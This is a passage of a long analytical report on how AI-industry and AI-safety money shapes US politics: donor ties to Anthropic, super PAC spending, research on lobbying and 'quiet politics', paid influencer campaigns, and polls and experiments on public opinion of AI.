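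A donor can weaken the link by selling AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere. Safety groups have already seen one fortune disappear, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic shares are safer, because the employees acquired the shares honestly and no bankruptcy court would demand the gifts back.

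Coefficient Giving is less dependent on Anthropic than these examples might suggest. Most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. The two organisations still have close ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also invites other wealthy donors to give through its funds, and says it is preparing for a possible wave of new money. If Anthropic's employees use those funds, Anthropic shares will fund more of Coefficient Giving's grants.

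### Unions, civil-rights groups and consumer groups

Critics who want stricter regulation make a different argument about the industry's funding of both sides. If the public debate is a contest between OpenAI's backers and Anthropic's, politicians may think they have heard every side once they have listened to those two. In February, Anthropic listed Public First's priorities as transparency about advanced models, a strong federal framework, export controls, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list doesn't include discrimination by AI systems, workers' rights or consumer prices.

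The AI Now Institute makes an earlier version of the argument. It says that in 2023 fears about human extinction "often eclipsed" the harm that faulty and discriminatory AI systems were already doing, and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. It also says philanthropic and official interest in those fears brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting measures were voluntary and companies helped design them. Its examples include Anthropic and Scale AI, a data company, working with government safety institutes on testing models.

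*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) looks at how companies use safety techniques, not at donors. It starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that companies can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it or by getting it changed. File-sharing software was a way to avoid copyright law, and lobbying is a way to change the law. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use AI safety techniques to get laws changed.

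Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers promise to add protections if a test shows a model has reached a certain level of ability, which implies that the tests are reliable. But in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic said the science of testing was so young that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes their voluntary promises look more scientific. Yew and Judge make a related point about training methods in which one AI system corrects another. Developers advertise these methods as needing little human input, and regulators may then overlook the many low-paid people whose work AI still depends on.

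Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to make AI safer, or show that a regulator chose weaker rules because of the techniques. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it, but others wanted the exemption too. Anthropic's position has also moved since 2024. It has asked for fines and a power to block releases, which a company that only wanted voluntary promises would have little reason to do.

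The claim that safety money crowds out other groups could mean that the groups get less attention or that their subjects do. The evidence on subjects is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed responses to three levels of job loss, the first at 5% unemployment and the second at 10%, with basic income among the options for the worst case. Job loss was therefore getting attention, though in a plan written by an AI company. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used the British AI safety summit of November 2023 to speak about people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory AI. The AI Now Institute quotes her speech as a criticism of the summit, but the speech also suggests that an event about extreme risks can draw attention to other risks.

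The New York race between Alex Bores and Micah Lasher also fits the argument poorly. The two networks spent more than $20 million on it, for and against Bores. Lasher won, and according to Rogelberg, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them on "our kids, our jobs, our environment". He also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. The networks' money did not keep those subjects out of the race, but Lasher had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which most candidates lack.

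There is less evidence that AI safety groups are drawing money or lawmakers' attention away from civil-rights groups and unions. To show this, someone would have to find foundations that cut grants to civil-rights groups in order to fund AI safety, or lawmakers who stopped meeting unions once the safety groups arrived. Neither the AI Now Institute nor Yew and Judge provides such figures. Unions are funded mainly by members' dues, so they are unlikely to lose much money to AI safety, although safety groups could still take up officials' time.

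Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* replies that quarrels between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction distract both groups from the industry's lobbyists, including about thirty at Meta. Transformer has an interest here, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving. But a union and a safety group can both oppose a ban on state AI laws, and the safety group's money then helps the union.

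### Have the funded groups opposed Anthropic?

Several safety groups and donors that depend on AI wealth have taken positions that could hurt Anthropic, which is evidence that this wealth does not control the safety movement. Jaan Tallinn favours speed limits and liability laws that could lower the value of his Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, but the center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic at first opposed. Public First helped the bill's author, Scott Wiener, win a seat in Congress. This is the weakest example, because Anthropic had by then endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

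METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and told Transformer that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large developers. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about extinction, had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees.

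These policies will matter more as the employees begin to sell their shares. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that would do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on funding from people who own them.

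Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone doesn't prove this, since Coefficient Giving says it turns down many proposals, even good ones, and its staff may think that a pause is the wrong goal or that protest is a poor way to reach it. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to get little of the money from Anthropic's shares.

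Shared beliefs can also keep a group quiet without anyone asking it to. Many people at the nonprofits that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its staff. In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of the field's money and has asked other funders to correct its "blind spots". Funders with the same background as Coefficient Giving's staff may not notice those blind spots.

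Silence is hard to document, but the Public First priorities that Anthropic published include nothing that Anthropic opposes. This may only mean that the company chose a group it already agreed with. They also leave out three policies that would threaten developers more than transparency rules do:

- **A general pause in developing more powerful models.** Anthropic wants governments to be able to block a particular dangerous model, which would let work on others continue.
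- **Strict liability**, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause even if it took reasonable care.
- **Breaking up the largest companies**, for instance by separating cloud businesses from the development of AI models. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, so this could hurt its investors as well as its competitors.

Leading the Future has even less reason to pay for any of them. A pause and stricter liability have some wealthy supporters elsewhere, including Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Breaking up companies is not among Tallinn's stated priorities, and a candidate who campaigned for it would probably need money from outside both networks.

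## The view that money matters most when few people are watching

A fourth view holds that money has little effect on issues the public follows closely and much more on technical questions that few voters have heard of. Critics of industry money and critics of safety money both assume that spending has a large effect on policy, but political scientists who have looked for that effect in American politics have often found it small or hard to detect. The fourth view tries to reconcile their results with the common impression that companies get their way. If this view is right, AI developers could lose a highly publicized vote and still get the definitions they wanted in the law that follows.

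### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Takeovers can bring layoffs and reorganisations, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules. Culpepper found that political parties and legislatures mostly stayed out, and organised managers largely made the rules themselves.

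Culpepper argues that parties have little reason to develop expertise in takeover law or to challenge managers over it, because learning the subject takes time and wins hardly any votes. They defer to people who already know it, many of whom work for companies. This changes when the public starts to care. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) describes how Swiss business lost a popular vote on executive pay even though it was united.

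Business can win even when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations also opposed an inheritance tax, and they helped turn opinion against it by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Attention therefore weakens an industry only if the public still disagrees with it after hearing its case.

Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to politicians' deference, not to campaign donations. Money still matters in his account because it pays for staff who know the subject and can answer an official's questions. Unions can also benefit from a lack of public attention. His 2021 article cites research on Denmark, where powerful unions make deals out of public view. By the same reasoning, the fellows safety donors helped place in Senate offices may have had more influence than the videos those donors paid for.

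### Donations and recorded votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government has to give away. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) returned to his question with newer figures. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion in the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

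One estimate implies that $192,000 in donations from sugar producers in 1985 secured the industry more than $5 billion over five years. If policy were that cheap, companies would donate much more. But 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, a fund through which a company's managers donate to candidates, and only 4% of these committees' donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

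Ansolabehere and colleagues also surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether donations changed votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Their own analysis used the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994, which scored how often members voted its way on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most two points, while a change in the member's party was associated with a difference of more than 30. Even the two points may only reflect companies giving to members who already agree with them. When the researchers compared each member with the same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

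They concluded that most people donate to politics much as they donate to charity, because they care about the cause or because a friend asked. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections. That pattern does not describe the four people who gave $12.5 million each to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a kind of group that did not exist until 2010. The analysis also concerns recorded votes, which are among a legislator's most visible acts. Weak effects on those votes fit the fourth view, but they can't show that money has more influence on less visible decisions.

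### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues looked at lobbying more broadly. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name their most recent issue. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers' services in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years. They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not those people worked together.

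The side with more campaign contributions got what it wanted on 47% of issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying did so on 52%. Resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. When one side pushes hard, equally strong opponents often respond. Rich and poor groups also work together, which makes it harder to link a group's wealth to its success. For example, telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a tax on phone service and recruited consumer groups to represent it in public, but Congress kept the tax.

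One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had that advantage on seven issues and kept the policy on six of them. Challengers had it on twelve, and policy changed on five of those, about the same rate as in the whole sample. These numbers are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for preventing policy change than for causing it.

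The study also presents a problem for the quiet-politics view. Nearly two-thirds of its issues attracted low or moderate attention. If money worked best on obscure issues, the study should have shown a stronger effect.

Supporters of the view can reply that existing policy already reflects earlier victories. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of banks that earned fees on federally guaranteed student loans and only had to keep what they had. The sample also probably includes too few matters that agencies or courts decide alone, because the researchers mostly interviewed lobbyists who dealt with Congress. Companies might do best on those matters. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean the study gives the view little direct support. Culpepper's main evidence is more direct, but it comes from four countries with political systems unlike America's.

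### Why blocking a law takes less money than passing one

Policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues after four years. One reason is that a federal bill usually has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president's office, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages.

The Senate's 60-vote rule is the best-known obstacle. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach a final vote, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 want. Opponents can therefore concentrate on the 41 senators who are easiest to persuade. Certain budget bills are exempt from the rule.

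Opponents have an advantage even without that rule. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages and has a 70% chance at each, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If supporters guarantee success at one stage by spending all their money there, that chance rises only to about 24%, whereas opponents who guarantee failure at one stage in the same way defeat the bill.

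Baumgartner and colleagues estimated how much resources helped each side, after allowing for factors such as opposition from the president. They compared sides that were poor relative to their opponents (the 20th percentile) with sides that were relatively rich (the 80th). Among defenders of existing policy, the poor had a 76% chance of success after two years and the rich had a 94% chance. Among challengers, the figures were 17% and 32%. More resources therefore helped defenders and challengers by similar amounts, and defenders needed less money mainly because their chance of success was already much higher. After four years, the benefit was weaker for defenders, and there was no clear benefit for challengers.

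Which side defends the status quo on AI depends on the dispute. Congress has passed no broad AI law, so developers who oppose federal safety rules only have to keep it from passing one. But when developers ask Congress to override state laws, the difficulty of passing legislation works against them, because they need 60 senators and safety groups need only 41 to block the bill.

### Access and free help

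Donations may affect whom officials meet even if they rarely change a vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested the effect on meetings in a field experiment published in 2016. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. About a third of the requests, chosen at random, described them as donors, and the rest described them only as local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that donating gets people access. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed policy.

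Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. A senator may care about twenty subjects but have enough staff to work seriously on only three. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and vote counts for a fourth makes it easier for the senator to work on that too. This help changes what the senator works on but not the senator's opinions, so a study of votes may find no effect.

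Baumgartner and colleagues observed similar cooperation. On one issue, an outside group drew up a list of legislators, and a friendly member of Congress and his staff approached the people on it. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. Safety groups can give the same kind of help, as ControlAI did when it wrote a bill for a sympathetic British politician.

Lobbyists' help with research and draft text should be most valuable where a legislator's office knows least, which fits the quiet-politics view. But the sponsor of a famous bill needs that help too, so Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that lobbyists are also useful on prominent issues.

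Donors can also affect how hard a politician works for a cause. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but would not press other politicians to do the same. The lobbyist thought the ally was hoping for donations from business, especially high-tech companies. This is only a disappointed lobbyist's interpretation, but if it is right, a study of votes would have missed money's influence on the politician.

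According to a Cato Institute review of the book, money guarantees a group a place in the contest, though not a win. The issues of the poor, by contrast, are missing from the congressional agenda. The first few million dollars, which pay for an office and some experts in Washington, may therefore have mattered more to AI safety groups than the next few million will.

### Whose preferences policy follows

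The conclusion of *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is harder to reconcile with the fourth view. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the wishes of middle-income and affluent Americans (the latter at the 90th percentile of income) and with the positions of interest groups.

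Gilens and Page found that the wishes of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they considered all three together, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell to 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, called the issues in the study "high salience" in *American Oligarchy* (2014). If public attention protected ordinary citizens, their wishes should have counted for more on these issues. The test is not decisive, because pollsters may ask about a proposal that few voters are following. Also, what affluent people want is not the same as what companies lobby for.

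Bashir (2015) disputes the statistics. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups agree that often, it is hard to tell which of them influenced a decision. Bashir simulated data in which the true influence of middle-income people was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method still estimated it at practically zero.

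Bashir also found that when middle-income and affluent people disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. When at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of affluent people did. His work undermines the claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence, but it doesn't show that they have as much as the affluent. In his simulations, a true figure near zero was still more likely to have produced the published result.

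Bashir's main criticism concerns the two income groups, so the finding that policy tends to follow interest groups still needs to be reconciled with Baumgartner's. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a few long-established groups get the policies they want, while the total spending on each side cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides did no better when they included organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

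### Predictions for AI

The quiet-politics view makes several predictions about AI policy that evidence could contradict.

If the view is right, developers will tend to lose votes that make national news when most of the public opposes them, especially if they are asking for a change in the law. Repeated victories on such votes would count heavily against the view. Researchers would have to decide in advance which votes were prominent, perhaps by counting news reports from the month before each vote. Otherwise a supporter of the view could call every industry defeat prominent and every victory obscure. Money may also attract attention, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that richer sides tended to be active on more prominent issues.

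If this view is right, developers should have more success influencing the technical details of bills. Many people worry about AI, but few know how a bill defines a "frontier model", which companies it exempts or when its duties begin. Researchers could compare successive versions of a bill with developers' written requests to see which ones legislators accepted. Some requests will succeed because they improve the bill, so it would help to compare developers' success rate with that of safety groups on equally obscure points. If developers did no better than those groups, the view would be hard to defend.

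Companies should also have an advantage when agencies turn a law into detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on the written comments that agencies invite before making rules. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later ones found that it did. The paper also examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups. This is a reason to doubt that companies win by overwhelming agencies with research. But the study didn't measure how agencies used the comments, and companies can also make their case in meetings.

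Some regulatory work may move out of public view. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that agencies increasingly avoid slow formal rule-making and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. If agencies regulate AI this way, outsiders will find it harder to take part and to measure the industry's influence.

Developers who oppose new rules should benefit when Congress does nothing. But most of the proposals that Baumgartner and colleagues tracked also failed, so an AI bill's failure is weak evidence that industry money caused it. The evidence would be stronger if AI bills failed more often than bills on other subjects with similar support. Researchers would also have to account for whether the administration was defending existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that the chance of policy change within two years was 6% when it was and 24% when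 it was not.

Developers probably have less influence over details on which they disagree. Culpepper's 2021 article describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests, and each fought for itself, once the government had decided to impose reforms after the financial crisis. Anthropic's support for a government power to block dangerous models could divide AI developers in the same way.

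The clearest evidence against this view would be developers succeeding as often in prominent votes as in obscure drafting disputes, after accounting for which side was defending existing law. That would mean public attention does not limit their influence.

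## Whether spending changes what the public hears and believes

On the quiet-politics view, developers lose when voters follow the issue and disagree with them. That gives developers a reason to spend money changing public opinion, and safety groups a reason to spend money keeping voters worried. Both sides have bought advertising since late 2025, though much of it leaves out the sponsor's main concern. Industry-funded commercials for candidates often don't mention AI, and a group worried about human extinction has paid for commercials about childhood and work.

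### Advertising for light regulation

Leading the Future launched its nonprofit, Build American AI, in autumn 2025 to advertise on issues rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal AI rules instead of state ones. The nonprofit had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). This money was still unspent, so it doesn't measure how much advertising people had already seen.

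Some early spending went to recruiting supporters. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Build American AI claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and hoped for a million by late May. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Google's and Meta's data that the advertisements used to collect sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March. If nearly all the names came from those advertisements, the group paid a little over a dollar for each, and about one view in 20 produced a sign-up. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". Typing contact details into a web page takes little conviction, though the supporters may well be real people.

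Some of the sign-up advertisements asked people to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Others said that "Congress must act now" or backed President Trump's call for a national standard. Transformer notes that the group had never explained what the standard should contain, so some people may have signed up thinking they were asking for stricter rules. Leading the Future used a related theme in its candidate advertising, with an early commercial against Alex Bores that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

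Build American AI also paid social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, lifestyle creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. Marketing agencies then offered money for videos about the threat from China, and some creators refused. The Insider, a Russian news site, quotes a sample script from WIRED's investigation in which the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI and might get hold of her children's data.

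Sponsorship is clearest in the first phase. On 1 April, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted about investing in American technology and marked the post as an advertisement without naming the client. The Insider later found that the text had changed to name Build American AI as a partner. OpenAI told WIRED that it had not funded the group and had no corporate ties to it.

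The clients of a larger influencer operation are harder to identify. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, connects tracking links shared by more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. At least two dozen of its campaigns concerned AI, and only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of the technology. One post named Build American AI, but most did not disclose that they were advertisements. The links are good evidence of Urban Legend's role, but they only weakly indicate who hired it. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed.

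These campaigns did not promote a single industry position. Several defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, while Build American AI was paying people to voice concern about Chinese AI. Others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke".

Much of the election advertising was not about AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on a commercial that called Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". Its only reference to technology was to investment in Texas that would "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune. The newspaper found that most commercials from AI super PACs there did not explicitly mention AI, and it linked this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of the technology. Both networks also chose names that reveal little, such as American Mission on one side and Defending Our Values on the other. An unknown but probably large part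 of the $117 million the networks spent on the midterms therefore could not have changed anyone's opinion of AI.

### Advertising for limits on AI

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million campaign called Protect What's Human. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the campaign's minute-long commercials. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and whether they will "be able to think for themselves". The other celebrates manual work and ends with a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

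A few months earlier, the same institute had gathered signatures from hundreds of prominent people for a ban on developing superintelligence. The passages Combs quotes from the commercials don't mention superintelligence or extinction.

Some campaigns later in the year were more direct. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed Team Human, in which video creators asked their followers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI development. The creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined, though that total counts people who follow several of them more than once. In November the research institute MIRI launched a video about extinction, and planned to show it in cinemas and to put up outdoor advertising in New York.

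On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction, rcc (2026) doubted that the MIRI video would work. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc complained that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would threaten anyone, and wrote that most viewers already think extinction would be bad but lack a reason to connect it with AI. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and would understand. Neither had data on how viewers reacted.

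### What the themes suggest about each side's polling

The groups' own polling isn't public, but their choices fit the published polls. In April 2026 Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported a survey that asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts in several areas. On job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps, and on privacy the figures were 63% and 13%. Competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more people said AI helps, by 38% to 32%. An advertiser looking for a popular argument for AI would choose competition with China, though a six-point lead is barely more than sampling error could produce in a survey of that size.

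The China theme also lets the industry's side talk about jobs without promising that AI will create any. It can warn in advertisements that jobs will go to China if America falls behind, without addressing how many jobs AI itself will eliminate. The "patchwork" argument similarly shifts the discussion from whether to regulate AI to which government should do it. Groups on this side advertise their support for a national standard, which suggests they don't expect voters to welcome having no rules.

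Data centres forced Build American AI to change its message. In August 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, that argued for building data centres in ways that benefit communities first. It praised the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who wanted companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) notes that in earlier CBS polling more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, even though many worried about the environment. The campaign therefore focused on local benefits, one of the few points on which the public already viewed data centres favourably.

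Safety groups have a similar problem with extinction. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Future of Life Institute's commercials about work and thinking for oneself address two of the three more common fears.

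Critics could call this a bait and switch, because the institute's priorities go well beyond protecting childhood. The institute can answer that the commercials openly ask for AI regulation and that members of a coalition can want it for different reasons. Public First Action's framing is harder to defend, because it presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

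### Experiments on warnings

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else in the news, which polls can't do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

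People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, and that fear of extinction leaves less of it for discrimination. However, the study tested brief exposure to headlines, not years of coverage.

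Longer texts can also change some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little effect. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. The analysis included the 97 of 100 people in that group who passed a reading test.

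After reading, these people viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for social impact and 37 times better for safety testing. These figures don't measure how much opinions changed.

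The result for safety testing is less certain than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may have attracted more pessimistic answers. They also had no control group for the warning texts and only compared the same people before and after. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the texts changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the central claim of many extinction warnings.

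*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026, taken before and after a live talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

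Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, if companies were largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The effect depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
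| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The self-described experts lowered their estimates, but there were only two of them, so that row is very weak evidence. The pattern among the others suggests that the argument has the largest effect when people first encounter it and would have less effect on the same audience a second time.

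The audience was already unusual when it arrived. Its median member put the risk between 40% and 60%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to skip the second, the shift would look larger than it was. Soares also co-authored the study with Kestin, and they acknowledge most of these limits. They did not check whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

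Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that among 111 AI experts, those least worried about catastrophe knew least about the concepts safety researchers use. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

Fewer published experiments have tested the industry's favourite themes. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with headlines about AI's benefits, but they did not test a commercial about China or a "patchwork" of state laws. Build American AI may have run private tests, but without published results, nobody can compare how much each side persuades the public per dollar spent.

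All three studies of warnings also measured attentive participants. Those in Hou and colleagues' study spent an average of 38 minutes on the task, earned $16.50 and had to pass a test on what they read. Someone who half-watches a 60-second commercial gets a much weaker version of the treatment.

### How American opinion has moved

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in both 2024 and 2025.

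The big change in Pew's series therefore came in the nine months after ChatGPT's release, more than two years before the Future of Life Institute's $8 million campaign. Advocacy may still have played a part, because the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction both appeared in the first half of 2023, and neither needed much money to make the news. Over the next two years, grants for AI safety grew quickly, but public concern did not.

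Several polls since then have found majorities with a poor opinion of AI, but they asked different questions:

| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% | 34% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Is your opinion of AI favourable? | 54% | 43% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |
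| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI do more harm or good to society? | Two-thirds | Not reported |

The March figures come from Newsmax's *Poll: Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026), and the exit poll figure from NDTV Profit. The two NBC results aren't directly comparable, so the rise of about ten points in eight months may not reflect a change in opinion. One poll asked people to weigh risks against benefits and the other asked whether they expected harm, and the March poll covered all registered voters while the exit poll covered only people who voted. Fox's surveys are also hard to compare. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reported that half of voters called AI good for day-to-day life in November 2025, and five months later only 33% said it helps people's daily lives. The second survey recorded 28% who thought AI made no difference, so much of the apparent fall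 may come from the wording.

Public opinion of AI probably worsened in 2026, though the size of the change is uncertain. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose sharply in September, which suggests that people were also thinking about it more.

In the October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally. The difference suggests that people judge AI partly by what they hear from others and in the news, which advertising and advocacy could influence.

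### What might have caused the change

Fear for jobs is widespread and much older than the 2026 campaigns. In Fox's November 2025 survey, 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and only 10% expected the reverse. Micah Roberts, one of the Republican pollsters on the March NBC survey, cited job fears as a reason young voters and women under 50 had especially negative opinions of AI. Fear for jobs helps to explain why opinion was poor at the start of 2026, but it can explain a later fall only if the fear grew.

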